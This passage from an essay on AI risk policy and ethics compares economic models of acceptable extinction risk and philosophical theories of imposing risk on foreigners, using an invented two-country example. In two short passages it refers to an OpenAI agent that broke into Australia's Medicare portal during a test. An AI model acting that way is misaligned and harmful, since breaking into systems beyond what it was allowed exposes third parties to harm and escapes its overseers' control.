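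A 2003 White House circular told agencies to consider domestic costs and benefits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*. The Obama administration counted climate damage worldwide, and the first Trump administration went back to counting domestic damage. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $50 worldwide and $7 domestically, in 2018 dollars. In effect, the Obama administration gave damage abroad a weight of 1, the same as domestic damage, and the Trump administration gave it a weight of 0. A weight of 0.1 would have produced an estimate of about $11.

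Both those estimates used a discount rate of 3% a year, the rate at which analysts mark down future costs and benefits. At 3%, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $23 today. At 7%, the other rate in the circular, it counts as about $3. Resources, an environmental economics magazine, reported that the first Trump administration's estimates ranged from $1 to $7. The lowest used the 7% rate, which reduced the weight given to people born later, in addition to the reduced weight given to foreigners.

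The domestic figure is also less reliable than it looks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn’t Use Best Available Science*, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, objected that the models behind it were not designed to estimate domestic damage alone. Domestic damage is hard to isolate because a flood in Thailand, for example, can close a factory in Michigan that relies on Thai parts. A national test for AI would have the same difficulty, because the state of origin could lose trade, investments and allies after a disaster abroad.

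The second Trump administration has mostly stopped calculating the social cost of carbon. Jeffrey Clark, the acting White House regulatory chief, issued a memo revoking a Biden-era figure of $190 a ton (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). In the memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly require, and to look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more. Even where court rulings oblige agencies to count emissions, he told them not to put a dollar value on the damage, because the uncertainties are "too great".

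A month later the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal limits on power plant emissions, and its analysis put no price on the climate damage, according to *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025). In February 2026 Trump revoked the finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which had obliged the government to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges. By September the agency had laid the legal groundwork to give up climate regulation altogether, though it was unclear whether the courts would allow it, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*.

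A government could make Clark's argument about AI too. Clark listed unknowns such as future economic growth, population and technology, and warned that uncertain dollar figures would mislead the public when officials set them beside more reliable ones. He is right that a guess can look reliable when it is stated as a precise number. But if officials count the savings to industry in dollars and leave out the damage, they are likely to treat the damage as zero, which affects Americans as well as foreigners.

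Foreign aid gives another clue to how much a government values people abroad. *Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) models a single world income tax designed by someone who cares equally about people wherever they live. Such a tax would lower inequality in consumption from 0.69 to 0.25 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. Actual aid moves far less money. By the paper's calculation, for the US aid budget to make sense, the United States would have to value foreigners only 16% as much as Americans on average, and people in the poorest countries as little as 1/2000 as much.

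In the invented example, a foreign weight of 0.16 gives a cutoff of 4.1%. A weight of 1/2000 gives 16.5%, almost the same cutoff as ignoring foreigners.

However, these estimates combine the value that Americans put on foreigners with the share of aid they expect to do any good. If they valued foreigners at 32% but thought half of all aid was wasted, the result would also be 16%. A state that holds back a dangerous AI system doesn't send money that a corrupt official could steal, so the weight that applies to AI could be much higher than the one Kopczuk and colleagues calculated. A rich country might also give little because it hopes other rich countries will pay.

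Aid budgets measure how willing a country is to help people abroad, but many people think it is worse to endanger a stranger than to fail to help one. Whether a country can justify giving little weight to gains and losses abroad is a moral question, and we can't settle it by looking at past budgets.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to replace G and L with estimates of what AI might bring. In *The AI Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest case, as SIEPR, a research institute at Stanford, describes it, AI makes people 50 times richer over 40 years but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The chance of extinction over the whole period is about one in three (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

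Whether people should accept this risk depends on how much extra money helps someone who is already rich. Jones first assumed that every doubling of consumption is worth the same, so that going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 improves a life as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. On that assumption, the one-in-three risk is worth taking.

He then assumed that the benefit of extra money fades faster. In one version, a person's first doubling of consumption is worth as much as all further increases combined, even if consumption grows without limit. The highest acceptable risk then drops to 2% or less, because further gains, such as a third flat-screen television, add too little to a life to justify much risk of extinction. So even if people agree about what AI will do, disagreement about how much rich people benefit from becoming richer can change the highest acceptable risk more than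 fifteenfold.

Jones also found that larger risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. The value of extra years falls off less than the value of extra consumption, because someone with plenty of money may still want more years to enjoy it.

His model uses a "representative agent", one imaginary person who stands for everybody. That person receives all the growth and also dies if things go wrong, so nobody can gain at another's expense, and the national and world tests have the same result. An official in Washington can't use the one-in-three figure to justify a project unless people in Ghana will also become 50 times richer.

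In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that someone will develop advanced AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person.

Jones's main case has a 1% chance of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones noted that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

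Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, for example, it would be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones calls this calculation selfish because it leaves out future generations. It also leaves out foreigners, since he uses American figures for the value of life and output. The result therefore estimates how strong a state's selfish reason for caution is when a catastrophe would also kill its own people.

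If the sum covered the whole world, valuing lives in dollars could count poorer people for less. Jones's figures make an American life worth about 180 times a year's consumption. If officials used the same ratio for someone who consumes $1,000 a year, that person's life would be worth $180,000, and one American would count for as much as 56 such people. Officials could do this even while believing that they were using a foreign weight of 1. To treat people equally, they would have to put the same dollar value on every life or count something other than money.

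### Years of life and the cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the gains and losses from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in years of life. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it will produce medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

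In the cutoff formula, G is 1,360 years and L is 40, so the highest acceptable risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 20/60, or about 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

The 97% applies to a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make it safer, though some people who might have lived for centuries will die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. A discount rate of 3%, which makes distant centuries count for less, lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

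He suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety when they have the real system to test. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military projects or less careful countries.

The short delays depend on Bostrom's assumption that people with 40 years of remaining life face a constant 2.5% chance of death each year. But he also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The rates differ because most people who have 40 years left will die towards the end of that time, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies. Using 0.76% in his formula raises the best delay in the 20% case from eight months to about eleven years. The actual best delay would be somewhat shorter,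 because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they get older.

Bostrom's calculation tests whether the world as a whole gains, counting everyone alive equally but leaving out future generations. He does not present it as a complete guide to policy. Even so, Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

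A delay can also be worthwhile for the world but not for the state of origin. Suppose that in the invented example, with a risk of 1%, waiting a year would halve the risk but reduce everyone's gain by 5%. The expected result for the world would improve from −1 to about +45. For the state of origin it would fall from 75.2 to 73.6, because the state would give up part of a large gain to avoid a small share of the loss. A government that considered only its own country's gains and losses would refuse to wait.

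### Disputed probabilities

Any value of p is open to dispute. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. He uses 1% in his main case.

A dispute about p affects the decision only if the cutoff lies between the competing estimates. In the invented example, the project passes the national test and fails the world test at both 5% and 10%. Researchers who disagree about the risk could therefore still agree on what to do if they agreed on whose gains and losses to count. But for a government with a foreign weight of 0.1 and a cutoff of 5.7%, the project passes at 5% and fails at 10%.

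Officials who are unsure of the risk should also weight each estimate by its probability, rather than use only the one they find most likely. Suppose they think the risk is probably 0.1%, but see a one-in-five chance that it is 10%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, roughly twice the world cutoff in the example. An official who considered only the likelier figure would approve the project.

The estimates can also be biased, because the people who want a project are often the ones who estimate its risk. If they can't credibly claim that the risk is low, they can raise their estimate of the gain instead. Changing the world's gain from 100 to 1,000 raises the world cutoff from about 1% to 9.1%. Proving that someone has exaggerated a future benefit is no easier than proving that someone has exaggerated a future disaster. The formula is still useful because officials who apply it have to state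 their assumptions, which others can then dispute.

### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Counting this as a loss can make the acceptable risk tiny. In the invented example, increasing the world's loss from 10,000 to 100,000 would reduce the cutoff from about 1% to 0.1%. In Jones's spending model, counting as many future people as are alive today raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output.

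A state could reach a similar conclusion without giving any weight to foreigners. If counting its own future citizens raised the state of origin's loss tenfold, from 400 to 4,000, the national cutoff would fall from 16.7% to 2%. A nationalist who counts future compatriots might therefore be more cautious than a cosmopolitan who counts only people alive today.

Future people would share in the gains too, and AI might protect them from other disasters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching a very capable AI against the dangers that humanity faces every year without it. In such a model, waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work removes more danger than that year adds from other causes. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own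 survival should accept even more risk, because they will die fairly soon anyway.

People also disagree about whether someone who is never born loses anything. Bostrom leaves future people out of his paper and says that including them would require a separate analysis. His 97% figure is therefore a poor guide for readers who think future people count.

### Who loses

A sum of gains and losses can be positive even when most people lose. Suppose, in Bostrom's model, that only one person in ten receives the new medicine because the state of origin keeps it for its own citizens and allies. The average gain falls from 1,360 years to 136, so the world test would allow up to a 77% (136/176) chance of killing everyone, even though nine people out of ten would get no benefit.

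One remedy is to give extra weight to people who are worse off, which philosophers call prioritarian weighting. Bostrom concludes that this favours building superintelligence sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong, have more to gain if it goes well, and can't wait as long.

This is true only if they receive the benefits. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but treats that as outside the scope of his paper. A sick woman in Malawi has good reason to want superintelligence soon if it will cure her. If the cure will go only to Americans, she has no reason to accept the risk, and giving her interests extra weight would count against the project.

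Even if her interests get extra weight, they are still one part of a total, so a large enough gain to other people could outweigh them, whatever complaint she has about the danger.

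## When it is wrong to expose people to a risk they have not accepted

Suppose two countries have ten million people each. A company in one of them, the state of origin, wants to launch an AI system. If it works, people there will gain ten years of healthy life on average, because they will be first to get the medicines it produces. People in the other country, the exposed state, will get a few of those medicines late and gain one month. Everyone in both countries also faces a 1% chance that the system will kill them, and nobody in the exposed state has accepted this risk.

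If the average person has 40 years left, a 1% chance of death shortens expected life by 4.8 months. On balance, each person in the state of origin gains about 9.5 years of expected life, while each person in the exposed state loses 3.8 months. The project easily passes the national test. It also passes the world test, whose cutoff here is about 11%, because the gains in the state of origin are about thirty times the losses in the exposed state.

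So a government could give foreigners' interests the same weight as its own citizens' and still approve the project. A woman in the exposed state might still object that the project risks her life for other people's medicine. Philosophers disagree about whether her objection should stop the project.

### Prohibition or compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick pictured a boundary of rights around each person, which others may cross only with that person's consent. He asked whether the law should punish people who cross it without consent, or allow them to do so as long as they pay for the damage.

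Nozick argued that paying victims is not enough to justify harming them without their consent, partly because of fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the victim was lucky. But if a stranger threatened to break the man's arm next month and promised him $2,000 if it happened, he would spend the month afraid. People who were never attacked would be afraid too, and no attacker would owe them anything. Nozick added that no amount of money can make up for some injuries, and that the attacker may be unable to pay. Someone who pays only for the damage also keeps all the profit, when the victim might have bargained for a share.

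Yet Nozick would not prohibit every crossing of a person's boundaries. Careful people cause accidents, and often nobody can ask the victims first because nobody knows who they will be. He would allow some acts without consent if asking would be impossible or very difficult, the act did not cause widespread fear, and the victims received compensation.

He saw three options for a risky act. The law could prohibit it, even if it turned out to be harmless. The law could allow it if the person responsible paid anyone who was harmed. Or the law could require payment to everyone exposed, including those who were unharmed. He gave no formula for choosing among them.

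Compensating only the victims won't work for the AI project. Nozick suggested that people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths by selling the right to that compensation while they were alive. A company might buy such rights from thousands of people if it expected a few of them to die each year. But it would pay nothing for compensation that it could collect only after a catastrophe that killed its own staff and everyone who owed the money. The state of origin would therefore have to get consent, pay everyone in advance or give up the project. Since most people would be frightened to learn they faced a 1% chance of death, Nozick's reasons favour prohibition.

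The state of origin might then ask for compensation for its lost gains. Nozick thought that people who forbid a risk should sometimes compensate those they restrict. If a society forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, he loses something nearly everyone else has, though he might never have hurt anyone. The people made safer should compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. But residents near a factory owe its owner nothing when they stop him from using an efficient but dangerous process, because he loses only his most profitable option. A country that gives up its riskiest AI is in the factory owner's position, because it can still grow in the way that nearly every other country does.

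### A system that benefits the people at risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. According to *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022), he holds that a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

A man who never drives, for example, is in danger from other people's cars, but in return an ambulance can reach him and his local shop can stock food. Exposing him to that danger is wrong unless he himself benefits from the road system, though he doesn't have to benefit from each car that passes. A large gain to drivers can't make up for a loss to him.

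The woman in the exposed state loses 3.8 months, so the project fails Hansson's condition if we judge it on its own. Its defenders would want to judge a wider system, and could point out that her country has vaccines, aircraft and the internet because foreigners took risks to develop them. But the wider the system, the easier it is for any project to pass. A reasonable limit is to count only the benefits she would lose if countries stopped taking this kind of risk. She will keep the vaccines whatever happens to the AI project, so they can't help to justify it.

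Even a small net gain might not justify exposing someone to a risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson argued that the usual model, which multiplies probabilities by the value of outcomes, leaves out part of what matters about risk. A person outside the state of origin could also call the system unfair if she gained two weeks on balance while people in that state, facing the same danger, gained 9.5 years.

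### Complaints before and after the outcome

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a theory called contractualism. As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, it treats an action as right if we could justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, and nobody can add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one, so preventing a million mild headaches would not justify letting someone die.

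Scanlon considered a principle that allows risky projects if people take a certain level of care. *Risks and impositions*, an online discussion, quotes a passage from his book in which he notes that anyone a project seriously injures has an obvious reason to reject this principle. The people who benefit may have a good reason to reject a stricter one. To compare these reasons, we have to decide whether to judge the injured person's complaint by what happened to her or by the risk of injury she faced beforehand.

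Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children three weeks of illness but kill one of them, and nobody can predict which. After the event ("ex post"), one child has lost a whole life and each of the others has avoided three weeks of illness. Judged this way, giving the vaccine was wrong, because the dead child's complaint is far larger than any other child's. Before the event ("ex ante"), each child faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, which shortens expected life by about 37 minutes for a child with 70 years left. Three weeks of illness is much worse than that, so every child has reason to accept the vaccine.

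Scanlon originally took the ex post view, on which, as Zameska explains, an outcome counts at its full value however unlikely it was. This view is hard to follow in practice. Barbara Fried argued in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) that many contractualist principles are really ways of adding up harms and benefits, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct that carries some risk.

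Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defended the ex ante view as an alternative. It lets contractualists approve the vaccine without adding up different people's benefits, because the vaccine improves every child's prospects.

The two views give opposite answers in the AI case. Ex post, someone in the exposed state could lose 40 years of life, whereas someone in the state of origin would miss out on only ten extra years if the project were stopped, so the foreigner has the stronger complaint. Ex ante, the foreigner's expected loss is 3.8 months and the citizen's expected gain is 9.5 years, so the citizen has the stronger complaint. Frick's view is most convincing when everyone's prospects improve, as with the vaccine, but here one group's prospects improve while the other's worsen. A contractualist could reply that making someone worse off needs a stronger justification than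 denying someone a gain. That may be right, but it is an extra principle, and it would have to be very strong to outweigh a difference of thirty to one.

Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between the two views as a dilemma. Contractualists who count actual outcomes have trouble justifying the risks that most public policy creates, but if they count only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their theory differs from adding up harms and benefits. The AI case supports the second worry, because when the populations are equal, comparing one person from each country gives the same cutoff as the world test.

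The two tests can give different results when the populations are unequal, but the difference does not always favour the exposed state. If the exposed state had a billion people, their combined loss would be more than three times the state of origin's gain, and the project would fail the world test. The ex ante view would still allow it, because no single foreigner loses as much as a single citizen gains. A rule against adding up complaints protects one person with a lot to lose from a crowd with little to gain, but it also lets a few people with a lot to gain impose small losses on any number of others.

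Critics have also objected that the ex ante view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victims will be. Suppose the government of a country of ten million people can save either one trapped miner or 1,000 people who will otherwise die of a disease. If nobody knows which 1,000, each person's chance of being among them is one in 10,000, so on the ex ante view the miner has by far the strongest claim. A commenter on *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this kind of result absurd. The view also gives a state an incentive not to find out which foreigners its AI will harm, because not knowing could weaken their complaints.

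Another objection to the ex ante view, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it can't explain why we owe compensation to people whom a useful but risky practice eventually harms. If they had no good complaint when they faced the risk, it is hard to see how being harmed by bad luck could give them one.

Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm that people suffer and the risk they had to live with. The woman in the exposed state would then have two grounds for complaint. Whether they would be enough to stop the project depends on how much weight each gets.

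### Disasters that strike everyone or no one

A 1% chance of death for each person can lead to very different death tolls. If the AI system designed a drug that everyone took and that killed one person in a hundred at random, about 100,000 of the exposed state's ten million people would die. The toll there would almost certainly be within 1,000 of that number. If the system instead had a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that killed everyone in both countries, there would be a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance that all ten million people in the exposed state would die. The expected number of deaths in the exposed state is 100,000 in both cases.

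The ex ante view treats the drug and the pandemic alike, because each person's chance of death is the same in both cases. But the two differ ex post. A government that approves the drug knows it will kill about 100,000 foreigners while most of its own citizens live ten years longer. The pandemic would also kill the people who hoped to benefit, so nobody would gain from anyone else's death. Some people would therefore find the shared risk easier to justify, though a contractualist who ignores probability would reject both.

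This defence works only if the people who decide on a risk share it. If the state of origin could close its borders and survive, its citizens would again be gaining longer lives by putting foreigners at risk.

In other ways the shared risk is worse. Doctors might notice the first few hundred deaths from the drug and withdraw it, whereas a sudden catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the mistake. After losing 1% of its people, a country can look after their children and carry on, but if everyone dies, its language, its institutions and all its future generations are lost too. Theories that compare one person's complaint with another's do not easily account for this loss, because it goes beyond what each person loses separately.

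The 1% may also reflect ignorance more than chance. Suppose the drug kills everyone with a particular gene and nobody else. One person in a hundred has the gene, but nobody knows who they are. The drug is certain to kill these people, even though a doctor would tell each of them that the risk was 1%. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount complaints by the objective risk people face, not by what we know. The carriers' complaints would then count in full.

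Much of the danger from an AI system could already be settled by the time a company has trained the model. The model may have a flaw that will lead to disaster, or it may be safe, and an estimated risk of 1% may mostly reflect how little the company knows. If the flaw is there, everyone has a much stronger complaint than they would have about a 1% chance of disaster. The company should at least look for the flaw before telling people that their risk is small.

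### Living under someone else's power

A project could improve everyone's prospects and still be objectionable because of who controls it. Maheshwari and Nyholm begin with trials of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where by December 2018 some residents were throwing rocks at the cars and slashing their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a Mr O'Polka's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," Mr O'Polka's wife complained. Companies had moved their tests from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law in Arizona required them to consult the residents.

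Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination, republican political theorists' term for power that someone can exercise over others at will and without penalty. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Similarly, people can object to someone's power to put them in danger even if they never come to harm.

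Maheshwari and Nyholm are most concerned about cases where the people at risk have less power than those who expose them, can't escape without serious loss, and can't control how the more powerful side uses its power. The people of the exposed state are in this position. They can't vote in the state of origin or inspect the company, and emigrating won't help if the danger is worldwide. Even Australia, a rich ally of the United States, had no law requiring OpenAI to report its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal.

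Compensation doesn't solve the problem, because people can accept it and still be at someone else's mercy. Maheshwari and Nyholm would extend Hansson's condition by requiring that the system of risk-taking not involve domination. They suggest giving the people at risk a say in the decision and a way to hold those who impose the risk accountable. Whether a government could accept a risk on its people's behalf is a separate question.

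Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can deepen an existing domination or extend it to a new part of someone's life, as when an employer who already controls a cleaner's hours also decides whether she will be exposed to a virus. They are answering an objection about employers, but a similar reply could be made to a sceptic who says that the AI project adds nothing new because the state of origin already dominates a weaker country through trade and military power.

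A harder objection is that if power alone is the problem, the state of origin still dominates foreigners after it cancels the project, as long as it could restart it at will. The complaint of domination is then about the relationship between the two countries, and a government can't use it to decide which projects to stop.

Maheshwari and Nyholm also seem inconsistent about benefits. They write that a dominating risk is likely to be wrong whatever its benefits, but they suggest that the benefits of throwing a frisbee in a park, where it might hit a stranger, can outweigh the domination. A state of origin could likewise claim that ten years of life for each of its citizens is a large enough benefit. Their best answer is that even a benefit to the person at risk may not be enough. They point out that Mr O'Polka might one day enjoy self-driving cars and can still object that nobody gave him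 a say.

### Would a right against risk forbid flying?

An airliner can crash on people who never agreed to that risk, and a power station can poison its neighbours. If everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, it seems nobody may run an airline or generate electricity. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

One reply is that the right applies only above a certain level of risk, but it is hard to say what that level should be. Nozick considered a fixed limit on expected harm. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, which suggests a limit of about one cent. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected cost of one cent, so that limit could forbid driving past a pedestrian.

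The reference entry *Risk Ethics* notes that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive a probability limit, and that a limit that ignores the benefits is implausible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

A separate risk limit for each project also lets risks accumulate. If a hundred AI projects each carry an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, together they carry about a 1% chance. Nozick saw that banning every small risk would be too strict, but that choosing which ones to allow seems to require a central authority. He was writing about people who live without a government, and states have the same difficulty because they have no government above them.

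Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the puzzles come partly from how we think about risk. He distinguishes risk as probability from risk as dependent on what normally happens. If a well-maintained airliner crashes, investigators look for a special explanation. If someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it and fires it at a stranger, the stranger's death needs no special explanation, even if the revolver has so many chambers that the stranger is no more likely to die than a passenger on the flight. A disaster caused by an AI system whose developers don't know how to control its goals would be more like the shooting.

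The other main reply appeals to reciprocity. Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to pursue their own ends. Hansson's condition can justify flying in a similar way. Someone who lives under a flight path may also fly, and probably receives goods that came by air. The exchange is never quite even. Nozick, discussing Fried's argument, pointed out that a child who dies from such a risk never gets a comparable benefit. But for most people the exchange is close enough to even to explain why flying isn't wrong.

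Reciprocity does much less to justify the AI project. The exposed state builds no frontier AI, so its people get no matching freedom in return. The United States and China do expose each other to similar risks, but that may not justify what either of them does. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two drunk drivers on the same road, each endangering the other. Neither is a safe driver just because the other is equally dangerous. Most other countries are in the position of pedestrians, who are exposed to the drivers' risk without imposing a similar one.

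The objection is also weak against a risk as large as 1%. The project would more than double the average person's yearly chance of dying, which is now about 0.76%. Even if we are unsure where to draw the line for flight paths, we can be sure that it lies well below 1%, at least when the people exposed get almost nothing in return.

### Verdicts on the case

No single concession would satisfy every theory. If people in the exposed state gained six months instead of one, they would benefit on balance but still have no control over the project. If they had a veto, they would no longer be dominated, but they would probably block the project unless they also gained more. Each fact in the last column would remove the objection or reverse the verdict if the rest of the case stayed the same.

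| Theory | Verdict | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Prohibit it: people would fear it, and nobody could compensate the dead | The people exposed consent, or the risk becomes too small to frighten them and everyone exposed receives payment |
| Hansson | Wrong: people in the exposed state lose 3.8 months each | They gain more than about five months each if the project succeeds, in a fair system |
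| Scanlon, judging after the outcome | Wrong: losing 40 years outweighs missing ten | People in the state of origin stand to gain more than 40 years each, as in Bostrom's model |
| Frick, judging before the outcome | Allowed: a gain of 9.5 years outweighs a loss of 3.8 months | People in the state of origin gain less than about nine months each if the project succeeds |
| Maheshwari and Nyholm | Wrong: people in the exposed state have no check on those who decide | They can challenge or stop the project without paying a high price for it |

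## How far a state may favour its own people

The government in that example gave a year of a foreigner's life the same weight as a year of a citizen's. Many officials would say they have no duty to do this, because citizens elect and pay them to look after citizens. Lutnick took this view for granted when he judged Fable 5 by its "alignment" with US interests.

Philosophers have mostly argued about national favouritism when discussing aid and trade, where the question is how much a rich country must give. Many who think it may give fairly little also think there are strict limits on the harm it may do to people abroad.

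### Does nationality change what a life counts for?

Cosmopolitans think everyone matters equally, whatever their nationality. Peter Singer (2004) describes his obligations to people close to him as no stronger than his obligations to anyone else. He quotes Henry Sidgwick, who reported the Victorian view that we owe kindness first to parents, spouses and children, then to other relatives, friends, neighbours and fellow countrymen, and perhaps to our own race more than to others. Hardly anyone would now defend favouring their own race, but it felt natural to the Victorians, so the fact that favouring compatriots feels natural is weak evidence that it is right.

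Charles Beitz reached a cosmopolitan view by another route in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). John Rawls had argued that inequalities within a society are fair only if they benefit its worst-off members. Beitz applied this principle worldwide, because countries depend on each other much as the members of one society do. He also argued that nobody deserves the advantage of being born in a country with oil. Similarly, a nurse in Ohio has usually done no more than a nurse in Lagos to earn first claim on what Anthropic builds.

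Equal worth doesn't by itself require each of us to treat everyone alike. A mother who feeds her own son first need not think he is worth more than the boy next door. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan argues that some relationships give people special reasons to favour one another that people outside the relationship don't have. He places nationality somewhere between family, where nearly everyone accepts favouritism, and race, where most people condemn it. He rejects the defence that people simply care more about their compatriots, because a racist could say the same about his race.

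### The case for putting citizens first

One defence of favouritism starts from the power that states have over their citizens. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, argued that a state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name. Citizens are both subject to the laws and, in a sense, their joint authors, so they can demand a justification for large inequalities among themselves. On this view, people in different countries have no shared authority of this kind, but they still owe one another relief from extreme suffering and respect for basic rights. Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, describes the result as egalitarian duties among fellow citizens and humanitarian duties among all people.

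On this view, the United States could give Americans first use of an AI-designed drug for hay fever without treating a Danish patient unjustly. If the drug cured malaria, a dying child in Malawi would have a much stronger claim to it.

Nagel's theory has the odd consequence that a state can owe people less by giving them no voice. The order of 12 June cut foreigners off from Fable 5 without giving them any say, so under his theory they could not demand equal treatment with Americans. A defender of Nagel can reply that foreigners keep their basic rights even without a voice, and that those are the rights that matter most when their lives are in danger.

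Miller (2005), in *Reasonable Partiality Towards Compatriots*, relies on the value of belonging to a nation. He argues that special duties arise within a group if the group is valuable in itself and not inherently unjust, and if the duties are an essential part of the relationship. Friendship is an example, since doing more for friends than for strangers is part of being a friend. Criminal gangs also have loyalties, but they are inherently unjust. Miller thinks nations meet the conditions, partly because a shared identity helps people to govern themselves and to support one another through a welfare state.

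*States of Risk* (2007) instead argues that compatriots owe each other more because they share certain risks, including abuse by their own government and the effects of its political choices. This argument could justify less national favouritism over AI than over other things, because if exposure to the same government's choices creates the special bond, people abroad who are exposed to the risks of a state's AI share some of that bond with its citizens.

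Officials can also appeal to their democratic mandate, but voters can't give them a right that the voters themselves lack. Voters choose officials to serve one country, much as a client hires a lawyer to argue one side of a case, and a lawyer may not poison the other side's witness, however much her client would gain. If a group of Americans had no right to endanger Kenyan patients for profit, they could not acquire that right by electing someone to do it for them.

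### Harming and failing to help

Most people would expect a much better excuse for harming someone than for failing to help. A man who walks past a beggar can say he was saving his money for his children, but he can't use that excuse if he takes the beggar's coins.

Miller divides the duty to respect human rights into four duties, which carry very different weight against a state's duties to its own citizens. The first is not to violate people's rights itself. This duty requires strict impartiality, so a state may not violate a foreigner's basic rights even to secure large benefits for its citizens. The other three are to provide what people's rights require, to protect people from third parties, and to step in when others have failed in their responsibilities. A state may give compatriots extra weight when it provides resources or protection, and its duty to step in is weaker still.

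People who accept almost no duty to help foreigners often still accept duties not to harm them. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* examines the view that we owe the foreign poor little or no help, and points out that it includes these duties.

A state of origin might accept all this but deny that it harms anyone. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and the US government only failed to stop it. If that description is right, the US government failed to protect Australians from a third party, and Miller would let it put Americans first to some extent.

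The description would suit New Zealand, which could not have stopped OpenAI either, but not the United States, the only state that could have forbidden the test. By keeping foreign police out of San Francisco, the United States prevents other states from controlling the danger there, and so takes on the job of controlling it.

Withdrawing a service is also hard to classify. Cutting off help without warning after people have come to rely on it can be closer to harming them than to declining a request. A hospital that had rebuilt its security around Fable 5 became less safe when it lost access on 12 June, and might have been better off never using the model, while a hospital that never had access lost nothing.

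Miller's strict rule doesn't cover everything. In trade and environmental cooperation, he sees real dilemmas between justice at home and fairness abroad, with no simple rule about which comes first. The cost of repairing a hacked website might raise a dilemma of this kind, but a risk of mass death does not, because it threatens people's most basic right.

### Burdens that only citizens may have to bear

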